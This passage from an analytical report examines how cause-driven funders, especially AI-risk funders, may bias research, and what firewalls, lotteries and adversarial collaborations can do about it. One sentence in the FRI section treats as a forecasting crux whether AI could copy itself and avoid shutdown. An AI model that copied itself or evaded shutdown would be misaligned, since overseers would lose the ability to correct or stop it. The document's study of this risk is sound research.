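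Funding is a poor explanation for the disagreement between the two studies, because three of Zhang's co-authors at SecureBio had also helped Hong's team. The disagreement is better explained by the difference in tasks, since a chatbot can supply most of what someone needs to answer a written question but can't do the lab work for them. Funders could seek an alarming result by paying for written tests, or a reassuring one by paying for lab work. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that neither result is a good guide to the risk today.

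Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, worked at METR, which had run a randomised trial in 2025 on whether AI made experienced software developers more productive. Hong and colleagues cite the METR trial among experiments that have often produced results at odds with AI's scores on standard tests. METR, which refuses AI companies' money, fairly checks its own concerns by running trials that can contradict the test scores, whereas the first SecureBio experiments did not provide such a check.

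### Forecasts that can be checked and forecasts that can't

Claims about AI risk usually combine a forecast of how fast AI will improve with a judgement about how much harm it will do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with AI's actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

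Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which relies heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy, so he was not a neutral scorer. But anyone can check the test scores and company revenues he used. His results are good evidence against the charge that people worried about AI had exaggerated its progress to attract money.

The record of AI progress so far is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than about when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2035 and a 4% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if someone built it. The overall risk is 1%. If rapid progress persuades the forecaster to raise the first figure to 75%, the overall risk rises to 3%. The record supports that increase in the first figure, but it hasn't tested the 4%, which is the figure a donor's or researcher's convictions can most easily influence.

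In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters differed on the risk of human extinction. Todd's scoring gives some reason to prefer the experts where the disagreement depended on the speed of progress. Neither group has a track record on the other points of disagreement. Waiting won't help much, because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and the scores will barely differ if no catastrophe happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.5%. If nothing happens, the standard method of squaring the errors gives them penalties of 0.0025 and 0.000025, both close to a perfect score of zero, even though one estimate was ten times the other.

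The experts' estimates could also be too high without any influence from funders. People who think AI is likely to cause a disaster have more reason to make a career of studying it, so the field may attract them before anyone applies for a grant. In the laboratory trial, the only one of these cases with an outcome to check, experts and superforecasters both overestimated how well novices would do with AI. The same kinds of forecaster therefore underestimated AI's progress and overestimated one of its dangerous uses, although a single trial is weak evidence for a general pattern.

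Open Philanthropy published outside reviewers' disagreements with a report by Joe Carlsmith, then one of its researchers, on the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that might seek power. Readers could then see how much informed people differed, which they can't do when a funder releases only its preferred estimate. This is evidence against simple suppression of dissent, but it doesn't show whether the dissent affected where the money went. A funder that picks its reviewers can also decide how much disagreement to invite.

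### Shared circles and the choice of questions

None of these cases shows a donor pressing a researcher to change a result. Selection is more plausible, because it can happen through ordinary judgements about who does good work. When Open Philanthropy explained its $5.5 million gift to RAND, it wrote that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work" in government and research. Its published criteria for AI governance grants include the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, gives each application to one investigator, who scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues may add scores, and the average has to pass a threshold.

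These criteria are sensible and don't include a preferred conclusion. But a grantmaker who thinks AI is very dangerous may see better judgement in applicants who agree, and so unintentionally select for that view.

The people involved also know one another. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), effective altruism has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety research, which has developed separately from AI ethics research. Errors can spread through such close ties without a funder's involvement. One reader of *Propaganda or Science* put more blame on deference than on Open Philanthropy, and admitted accepting headline results about biological risk because the subject was outside their field.

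Career programmes can reinforce a shared view by teaching it to newcomers. Matheny spent part of Open Philanthropy's money on a programme to train people in technology policy, and its graduates may later advise the governments that the research is meant to inform. But training can also expose people to criticism. A strategy curriculum from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, links to 1a3orn's post.

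Companies also influence which questions get studied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI research from five companies with that from six leading American universities. The companies' papers on safety and reliability attracted more citations in total, and the two groups concentrated on different subjects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined which kinds of safety research companies have reason to do themselves, partly to help governments and philanthropists decide what else to support. A donor who funds the neglected subjects deliberately skews what the field studies, but the resulting literature may be more balanced than what the companies would have produced alone.

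### The complaint that grantmakers prefer research to advocacy

Some campaigners accuse the same funders of favouring research over advocacy. The head of an advocacy group that several of them had declined to fund estimated that American work on AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He thought that grantmakers, many of them former researchers, were more comfortable with research proposals and sometimes on friendly terms with the people who wrote them. He argued that without written scoring rules, nobody could tell whether grantmakers' decisions reflected their principles or their personal preferences.

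The funders had other reasons for refusing. Open Philanthropy told the group that it doubted the group's lobbying record and that money for lobbying organisations was scarce, partly because American tax law treats gifts to them less favourably. Having been turned down, the group is also not well placed to judge whether the money went to better projects.

A funder's preference for research over advocacy affects how much research exists, not which way its findings lean. If anything, that preference counts against the harsher of 1a3orn's two explanations, since a donor who cared only about persuading governments would have an obvious reason to hire more advocates. But research and advocacy overlap. The Centre for the Governance of AI's policy paper supported its recommendations with experiments that had no control group, and a legislator would have had to follow the footnotes to learn that the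 control group was missing.

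## Rules that separate a cause funder from the findings

A *firewall* is a rule or institution that keeps a funder from influencing how researchers design, analyse or publish a study. Universities and journals adopted most of their firewalls with companies in mind. The usual ones are disclosure of funding, a ban on sponsors taking part in the analysis, a guaranteed right to publish, and refusal of the money. A foundation can easily obey most of these rules, but they may do less to prevent bias towards a cause than bias towards a product.

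### Disclosure

Most research on such rules concerns disclosure by authors. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), a scoping review of drug and device research, covers 81 papers containing 116 analyses. Ninety-one of the analyses looked at whether journals and other institutions had conflict-of-interest policies, whether authors complied, or whether their declarations matched other records. The review concluded that disclosure isn't particularly effective at reducing bias, and called for research on other kinds of rule.

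Declarations are often incomplete. One of the 81 papers looked at doctors who received at least $1 million from a single orthopaedic device maker and then published in the field. Only 15% consistently named the company.

Complete declarations may not help readers much either. American obstetricians and gynaecologists told researchers that doctors should discount claims by authors with a conflict, but they didn't discount them in a randomised simulation. In a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Considering Models, Processes, and Principles to Protect Research Independence and Quality* (2023), the Cornell researcher Sunita Sah cited evidence that disclosure can make some doctors less willing to prescribe a drug, however rigorous the study. She argued that responses are erratic because readers can discount a finding correctly only if they know how far the conflict has biased it.

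A foundation's name may not reveal even the direction of the bias, so a more useful disclosure would state the foundation's preferred conclusion, as recorded before the study began. The 2025 review does not show whether this would work, because it covered only ties to industry.

Sah thinks disclosure works best when it leads people to turn down money that would create a conflict of interest, so that they can declare none. Researchers who see nothing embarrassing in a charity's grant will have little motive to do that.

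### Control of analysis and publication

In 2005 the medical journal *JAMA* began requiring an independent statistical analysis for papers whose sponsor had been involved in analysing the data. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist who spoke at the same National Academies workshop, said it was worth finding out whether the requirement had made papers more objective.

A rule like this can work on a foundation because it blocks interference whatever the motive. But applying it requires knowing who represents the funder, and in the New Family Structures Study it was unclear whether Wilcox did. An independent statistician might not have improved that study much, since anyone who compared the same two groups would have found the same gap.

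The right to publish also protects researchers from any kind of funder. A study at the University of California, San Francisco, strongly influenced this rule. It found that Synthroid, a branded thyroid drug, was no better than generic versions, but the contract gave the sponsor final approval over publication, and the paper came out only after a delay. The University of California now bans such contracts. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, most American and Canadian research universities let sponsors delay a paper only briefly, usually for less than six months, to protect confidential information and prepare patent applications.

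Funders other than companies also try to interfere. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed authors of trials on nutrition, exercise, sexual health, smoking and substance use. Governments pay for much research of this kind and may have a policy to defend. Buckley (2022), in *Stakeholder controls and conflicts in research funding and publication*, reports that 18% of the 104 authors who replied said a funder had tried to influence publication. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the survey, gives the response rate as 50%, so the figure would be about 9% even if this had happened to none of the authors who didn't reply. The researchers chose trials by topic, so the survey doesn't give a separate rate for foundations.

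A right to publish doesn't help if researchers choose to withhold their results. A duty to publish would cover this self-censorship as well as delays imposed by sponsors. In an older survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% had delayed publishing by over six months, and 28% of those had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. That is about 6% of everyone surveyed, and it includes both kinds of delay.

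### Refusing the money

Truth Initiative, the anti-smoking nonprofit, wants journals and scientific societies to exclude the tobacco industry altogether. Its *Model Conflict of Interest Policy Framework to Protect Scientific Integrity* (2025) suggests that these organizations define the industry, choose a period for disclosure (such as the past five years) and plan how to tell whether the policy works. Its sample goal is to stop the industry and its agents from publishing, presenting or becoming members.

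The framework reproduces the policy of the *BMJ* and its sister journals as a model. With rare exceptions, these journals refuse work funded even partly by the tobacco industry or written by authors with personal financial ties to it. They count e-cigarette makers and industry-supported organisations as part of the industry, and may retract a paper if they learn of an undeclared tie.

Truth Initiative's framework includes no question about a cause funder's own interest. A journal that adopted it would ask whether an author had taken money from Juul, but not whether a grant came from a charity that campaigns against Juul's products. A vaping study funded by Truth Initiative itself would get no extra check.

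The companies' record is a good reason to treat them more strictly. But if funders on both sides bias research, excluding one side can make the literature less accurate. Suppose a journal receives 100 equally good studies of whether e-cigarettes help smokers, and 55% of unbiased studies would be favourable.

| Funder | Studies | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| E-cigarette companies | 40 | 36 |
| Anti-vaping charities | 40 | 8 |
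| Funders with no preference | 20 | 11 |
| All studies | 100 | 55 (55%) |
| All except company-funded studies | 60 | 19 (32%) |

The journal would be most accurate if it published only the 20 studies from neutral funders. Excluding only the company-funded studies would make it less accurate than publishing everything. However, the figure for the charities' bias is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If the charities' studies are unbiased, excluding only the company-funded studies would make the journal more accurate.

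If researchers also refused foundation money, some questions would have no funder, and refusals like Michael Rosenfeld's can leave a study without its most useful critics.

### Why obeying the rules isn't enough

A funder can follow every rule of conduct and still slant a field through its choice of teams. Suppose the 20 teams funded by the donor who campaigned against a chemical all name the donor, analyse their own data and publish whatever they find. Their estimates still average 64 deaths per million people, compared with 50 for all 100 teams. The rules prevent funders from pressuring researchers, which this donor never did, so the average will change only if somebody else chooses the teams.

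In a 2019 interview with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, public-health researcher Andy Tan described three ways a vaping company's money could fund research without the company controlling how it is spent. Legislators could tax its products and spend some of the revenue on research, a court could order it to contribute, or it could give voluntarily to a body it doesn't control. Only voluntary giving is likely to suit a foundation, which has no product to tax.

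### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, is a long-running example of such a body. In 1977 Congress required carmakers to test the health effects of vehicle emissions. The carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written by HEI's president at the time of publication, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The carmakers and the EPA set up HEI together in 1980.

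The National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023) describes how HEI keeps its sponsors away from the findings:

1. The EPA and the car industry share the cost of the core programme equally, and both must approve HEI's board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without the sponsors' approval. Nobody on the research committee may work for the EPA or the main industry sponsors.
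3. The research committee invites proposals and chooses among them.
4. Researchers can publish in journals without HEI's permission, but must also give HEI a full report of all their analyses.
5. The review committee, which had no part in the study, writes a commentary. HEI publishes the results with it, whether they are positive or negative.

HEI also takes no positions on policy, because its board worries that people would think its later findings were meant to support those positions. A campaigning foundation can't follow this rule itself, but it could require a research body it funds to do so.

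The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Plan 2025–2030* (2025) drew on advice from the institute's sponsors, other officials and companies, and nongovernmental organisations. This gives the sponsors some influence over which questions researchers study. But because the sponsors have opposed interests, each can propose questions that the other might prefer to avoid.

HEI's findings haven't all suited one sponsor. In the late 1990s, the EPA, industry and Congress asked for a reanalysis of two studies behind a new standard the EPA was considering for fine particles in the air. HEI obtained the data and confirmed the original conclusions, which supported the case for regulation. A later HEI experiment exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on the heart and circulation, though it confirmed effects on breathing.

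*Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early outside assessment by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective. It also suggests that a sponsor gives up some policy relevance, since the EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and up to 56% may have been less useful to it. In return, the EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it spent.

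This evidence is encouraging, but it consists of a few examples and the opinions of people who were paying for the work. A better test would compare HEI's studies with studies of the same questions funded by the EPA alone or by carmakers alone.

The EPA and industry also no longer contribute equally. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that the EPA's grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The fall is partly due to timing, because the EPA's previous grant ended that March. But HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, lists the replacement grant at $15 million over five years, down from the $25 million over five years reported in EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. At that rate, the EPA will supply about 36% of the combined total if industry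 contributions don't change. However, the EPA has more than doubled its separate contracts with HEI for energy research.

### What to do when all the donors agree

HEI's sponsors can each veto a board that favours the other. If three foundations that all consider AI dangerous set up a similar institute, they might readily approve a board that shared their view. The institute's committees would be independent of the foundations but might still choose researchers who shared that view.

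The foundations could replace the missing veto by giving one to people who would lose if the donors' preferred conclusion were accepted. A foundation that campaigns against beef, for example, could let a ranchers' association approve half the board. The association would have to choose for itself, because a foundation that picks its own critics may pick mild ones. The ranchers might use their position to obstruct the work, so, like HEI's sponsors, they should approve the board but not individual studies. They would also have less reason to cooperate than HEI's sponsors, both of whom have paid for the research.

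Some causes have no organised opponents, or only opponents with a product to sell. In those cases, a national academy or research council with no stake in the answer could appoint the board.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses what causes cancer, admits experts with a conflict of interest to its meetings as "invited specialists". They answer questions but don't help to draw conclusions. A foundation's staff could share their knowledge with a grants panel on the same terms.

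Donors may not accept this loss of control. Lisa Bero worked at two institutions that tried pooling companies' money so that no company could direct it, and the companies withdrew. A foundation that wanted accurate answers would have less reason to withdraw than one that wanted a particular answer, though it might still do so because it thought its own staff could choose researchers better.

### Lotteries among sound proposals

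A funder can also leave part of the choice to chance. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that in 2013 New Zealand's Health Research Council began having reviewers remove weak proposals and a lottery decide among the rest. Wellcome, a British health charity, used a variation for grants to improve research culture. Its committee sorted applications into gold, silver and bronze groups, according to *The Luck of the Draw*. Gold applications had priority, bronze ones did not, and a computer program chose at random among the silver.

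A lottery removes less bias if the reviewers already lean towards the donor's view. Suppose they rank the 100 teams by their estimates of the chemical's deaths, fund the top 10 (gold), reject the bottom 30 (bronze), and draw another 10 from the 60 in between (silver). The gold teams' estimates average 67.5 and the silver teams' about 53, so the 20 funded teams would average about 60, only slightly better than the 64 when the donor chose. Teams drawn by lottery from all 100 would average 50.

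The Volkswagen Foundation tested a lottery between 2013 and 2021, choosing some eligible projects by jury and others at random. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that grantees became more diverse, with more women and early-career researchers, and that the two groups of projects did not differ in publications or patent applications. Another German foundation held its lottery before expert review, and *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* also reports a lower estimated cost for that approach.

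These results suggest that a donor loses little scientific output by drawing lots among good proposals. They don't show whether the findings became less favourable to the funder. A campaigning donor might care more about whether a project helps the donor's cause than about how many papers it produces. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* reports that funders adopt lotteries mainly for fairness, but also to support a wider range of topics and methods. That wider range could reduce selection.

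### Changing the terms of grants

Funding from several donors makes a grantee less dependent on any one of them, but it offsets their biases only if the donors want different things. Each donor also has to share control and credit. The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology had both industry and philanthropic funding, and its published main result was null, but one trial can't show whether the mix of funders made a difference.

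Long, unrestricted grants, such as Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts to RAND, let researchers change direction without asking permission, but the donor can't stop a project that is going badly. Such grants also do more to reduce pressure on researchers than to reduce bias in who gets funded, because a donor who can't steer the work later has more reason to choose people who already agree. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* presents the effect of flexible funding on researchers' behaviour as something philanthropies could test.

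An *exit grant* temporarily supports a grantee after the funder decides not to renew. Suppose a renewal lasts three years, and researchers have a 75% chance of one after a welcome finding and a 40% chance after an unwelcome one. An unwelcome finding then lowers their average funding from 2.25 years to 1.2, a loss of 1.05 years. If the funder promises one year of support to everyone it doesn't renew, the averages rise to 2.5 and 1.8 years, and the loss falls to 0.7 years. The funder pays for this with money that could have gone to new projects.

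Evidence Action had similar protection because it could move its leftover No Lean Season money to deworming after the bad result instead of losing it. Like long grants, exit grants mainly reduce pressure. They affect selection only by helping researchers with unwelcome results stay in the field.

If a foundation published the proposals it rejected, outsiders could check directly for bias in its selection by comparing the methods and earlier conclusions of the applicants it funded with those of the applicants it turned down. Wellcome took a smaller step by publishing its criteria, the weight it gave each one and the code for its lottery.

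Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing rejections changes what a foundation funds. The foundation would have to defend its decisions in public, and applicants might worry about embarrassment or rivals taking their ideas. A foundation could reduce these problems by waiting two years to publish, or releasing only a short summary and the reviewers' scores.

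## Paying sceptics and opponents to test the claim

A funder with a cause can pay people who doubt its preferred conclusion to test it, without handing decisions over to independent panels or lotteries. The most formal way to do this is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree settle what a study's possible results would mean, then design it together.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

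The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named this method adversarial collaboration. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he traced it to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when her tests went against him.

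His explanation was that people find it hard to foresee how their theory could survive a bad result, but easy to adjust the theory once they know the result. Written predictions make such adjustments visible.

Kahneman worked out a protocol with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his research on judgement. One of their disputes, according to *Adversarial collaboration (dispute protocol)*, was whether people in Kahneman's experiments had understood the word "and" as he intended. They chose Barbara Mellers, a psychologist both of them trusted, as arbiter. Combined with the version that the University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project* now promotes, the protocol runs roughly as follows:

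1. Each side describes the other's position until the other side accepts the description as fair.
2. The two sides design a test that both consider fair and that could change their minds.
3. Each side writes down what it expects to find. The arbiter keeps the records and settles disputes.
4. Both accept beforehand that the first study may be inconclusive, and each may propose a further experiment.
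5. They publish the results together, whichever side the results favour.

In some projects a neutral team also collects the data. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025) used a referee and registered four hypotheses on which the two sides had made competing predictions. One side also committed in advance to calling the level of support for restrictions a problem if it exceeded 20%.

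Kahneman thought the main benefit came at the design stage, because researchers unknowingly choose experiments that are likely to support their own view. A funder's influence is also hardest to detect at this stage. For example, a beef producer can get a reassuring result by comparing beef with chicken, unless a campaigner against beef has to approve the comparison.

### How often people finish, and whether they change their minds

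Nobody knows what share of adversarial collaborations fail, because most failures leave no publication. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects, one of which had broken down. The 29 who replied came from 13 projects, all published or nearly finished.

A contest on the blog Slate Star Codex gives a rough upper limit on the share of amateur adversarial collaborations that are finished. The blog's *Adversarial Collaboration Update* (2019) listed seven registered teams in July, and at least four more pairs announced in the comments that they had teamed up. Its *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Entries* (2019) reported that eight teams had submitted their work by December. At most 73% of teams therefore finished, and the share is lower if others formed without announcing it.

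Professional scientists also have trouble keeping collaborations going. In *Generative Adversarial Collaborations*, Blohm, Peters and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of 15 teams that a neuroscience conference brought together. Some got stuck after the opening workshop. By then the senior members had enjoyed the debate and met new people, and they didn't need another publication. Blohm and colleagues recommend giving junior researchers a leading role and finding even a little money, which helps hold people to their commitments.

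In the survey by Isch and colleagues, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The 34% figure probably overstates how often people change their own minds, because the question was whether *either* side had shifted. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

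The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a sister of the foundation that paid for the prayer trial, helped to fund the survey and had an interest in the answer. In *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, the foundation describes a form of adversarial collaboration as its "signature approach to grantmaking" and commits $30 million to research on consciousness, mostly through up to five such projects. Isch and colleagues were open about the weakness of their sample, but a funder that had already adopted the method would have welcomed their conclusion that it is worth the effort.

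The consciousness projects require theorists to promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Kahneman predicted that they would break this promise in good faith. After the first results came out, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* judged that if one of the two theories tested "did not win, its contender certainly did worse".

Kahneman didn't think stubborn participants were a reason to give up the method. Other scientists can see when someone is defending a theory only with excuses, even if that person can't. A foundation could benefit in the same way if its grantmakers are more open-minded about the results than the people who produced them.

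### The Nutrition Science Initiative

The science journalist Gary Taubes and the physician Peter Attia launched the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) in 2012 with money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Its official purpose was to find out what causes obesity through larger, more rigorous experiments. Guyenet, in *Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) in retrospect*, argued that in practice it was meant to investigate Taubes's favoured explanation, the carbohydrate-insulin hypothesis. This holds that carbohydrate makes people fat by raising insulin, a hormone that promotes fat storage, and not simply by supplying calories. Guyenet, a critic of the hypothesis, wrote that NuSI's early materials showed a strong belief that the experiments would vindicate it.

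The founders nevertheless recruited researchers who disagreed with them and left them in control of the experiments. One was Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health. His mathematical models predicted that cutting carbohydrate, and therefore insulin, would barely change how many calories people burn, whereas the founders' theory implied a substantial change.

Hall helped lead a roughly $5 million pilot study that kept 17 overweight or obese men in metabolic wards for two months. These are hospital units where researchers can control everything people eat and measure the energy they use. The men switched to a *ketogenic* diet, which is very low in carbohydrate, without any change in calories. This matters because people who give up bread and sugar often eat less overall, which could itself explain any weight they lose.

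Hall and his colleagues published the study in 2016. It didn't vindicate the founders as they had expected, and they fell out with the researchers they had paid about what it meant. The argument has continued, and in 2025 Uncertainty Principles' *NIH Nutrition Research Takes it on the Chin*, a newsletter article sympathetic to Hall's critics, summed up their attitude to such experiments as "you haven't done it yet", meaning that they might be persuaded, but only by a better study. That may be a fair criticism of a 17-person pilot, but Treisman and Kahneman also told each other this after every unwelcome result.

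In June 2018 *Wired* reported that the initiative, which it called a $40 million crusade, had collapsed. Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) described this as a familiar story in which an outsider with a bold idea wins over a donor, receives a huge grant and has produced little a few years later.

Guyenet, in *A more complete picture of the collapse of NuSI*, corrected parts of his account after speaking to Attia and Hall. He explained that a board committee with no executives or employees on it had set the executives' pay. The Arnold Foundation's grant had covered that pay and all other overheads, with the foundation's knowledge. Dependence on one donor was a more serious weakness than the salaries. Hall could publish an unwelcome result because he controlled the study and had a government job, but the initiative needed the donor's continued support to pay for the larger studies that might have settled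 the argument.

### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the temperature records that climate scientists relied on. He assembled about ten scientists, including the Nobel prizewinner Saul Perlmutter, to reanalyse weather station data. Drumm (2011) gives the project's total funding as $623,087. The largest contribution, $150,000 (24%), came from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, and The Register (2011) reports that Bill Gates gave $100,000. Another foundation managed the money.

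The Los Angeles Times article *Berkeley scientists' climate data review puts them at center of national debate* described Muller as a longtime critic of the scientific consensus. According to Scientific American, the liberal blogger Joe Romm questioned the motives of Muller's group because of its Koch funding, before it had released any findings.

The team tested sceptics' main complaints about the record. Some sceptics said that many weather stations were badly placed, for example near a source of heat. If that had created a false warming trend, temperatures should have risen faster at unreliable stations, but KQED reports that they rose by similar amounts at reliable and unreliable ones. Another complaint was that cities hold heat, so their growth could make the whole planet seem to warm. The team found that cities are warmer, but that rural areas, which cover much more land, were warming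 too. It also checked whether earlier groups had skewed the trend through their choice of data.

In October 2011 the team announced that the warming was real and close to earlier estimates. Muller went further in 2012. Legal Planet's *Muller Serves Up a Koch Zero, No Ice* (2012) quotes him calling himself "a converted skeptic" and concluding that humans were "almost entirely the cause". The weather station tests can't support his conclusion about humans, because they show whether the planet has warmed, not what caused it.

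Many climate scientists were unimpressed. *Berkeley earthquake called off* (2011), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, compared the news to a man finding that the sun rises at dawn. The climate scientist Michael Mann took "ironic satisfaction" in seeing Koch-funded research confirm the mainstream view, according to the National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*.

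The committed sceptics mostly kept their views. Anthony Watts, a prominent contrarian blogger, had said beforehand that he would accept whatever the team found, but SourceWatch's *Berkeley Earth Project* reports that he resisted the results. The climate scientist Judith Curry accepted that temperatures had risen since 1960. After Muller's 2012 article, she argued that the real question was whether human activity or natural variation was the main cause. Muller's change of mind is therefore unusual, and may be partly because he did the analysis himself.

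### Forecasters who disagree about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

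For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
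| AI better than humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but the sceptics' arguments explain only part of this. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a different reason, that AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

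Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected a more general difference in starting point. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many species that died out after humans arrived.

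Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. In one of their illustrations, a worried forecaster starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because a forecaster who expected the answer to raise or lower the estimate on average should already have changed it.

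One of the best real cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So even after a good test over a few years, almost all of the disagreement would remain.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* drew different but reasonable lessons from the concerned group's reliance on long chains of argument, and neither lesson depends on who funded the study. One reader suggested that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue in steps, while a sceptic can point to history. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that failing to persuade good forecasters was still a strong sign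 that the argument was weak. This reader added that people who work on AI safety had more to lose by changing their minds, because their work would matter less.

Open Philanthropy influenced the design. Its staff helped choose who represented its own side, and Karnofsky was among those who commented on the report. But FRI published a result that was awkward for its funder. Skilled forecasters still put the risk at about one in 800 after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

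### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy also invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The rules on its website offered $225,000 for six winning entries. Schukraft reports 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winners, listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, included Quintin Pope, David Wheaton and a team of three led by Basil Halperin. Open Philanthropy gave FRI a separate $75,000 prize, explaining that it wanted challenges to the outlook behind its AI grants.

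One reader thought the winning essays, taken together, implied that Open Philanthropy should worry less, and asked how much its views had changed. The organisation replied that its staff held a range of opinions and that the essays had not changed the judges' views much. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their outlook, and could think a challenge was good without being convinced by it.

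Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have attributed any change in its grants to the contest. Its spending on AI and biosecurity later rose steeply. Rapid progress in AI could justify that increase even to someone partly persuaded by the essays, so the spending doesn't show that the judges ignored the essays. The two sets of prizes totalled $300,000, less than 0.2% of what Open Philanthropy spent in 2024.

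### Newer attempts to map the disagreement

Later researchers have tried to study the dispute over AI risk without months of meetings. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to extract the main arguments of optimists and pessimists from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals, which was similar to what FRI had found. With this approach, a podcast host rather than the donor chooses the sceptics.

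*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. It presents this as a gap in "safety literacy" that affects how people judge the risk. The cause could also run the other way, because people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. A committed sceptic might have described the same pattern as enthusiasts talking to one another. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides would have had to agree on the wording.

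AI may also make adversarial collaboration cheaper. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used AI to help opposing psychologists test their theories. In a dispute about AI risk, though, the company that built the model would have a stake in the answer.

### Who chooses the sceptics, and who pays them afterwards

A donor that selects its own critics can choose people who disagree with it only a little. The two projects that produced the clearest tests, NuSI and Berkeley Earth, avoided this. NuSI recruited a scientist whose published models contradicted its founders' views. A sceptic started Berkeley Earth and the donors then joined him, so no foundation had to decide which critic was reasonable. FRI chose mostly superforecasters, who are known for the accuracy of their past forecasts rather than for their opinions about AI.

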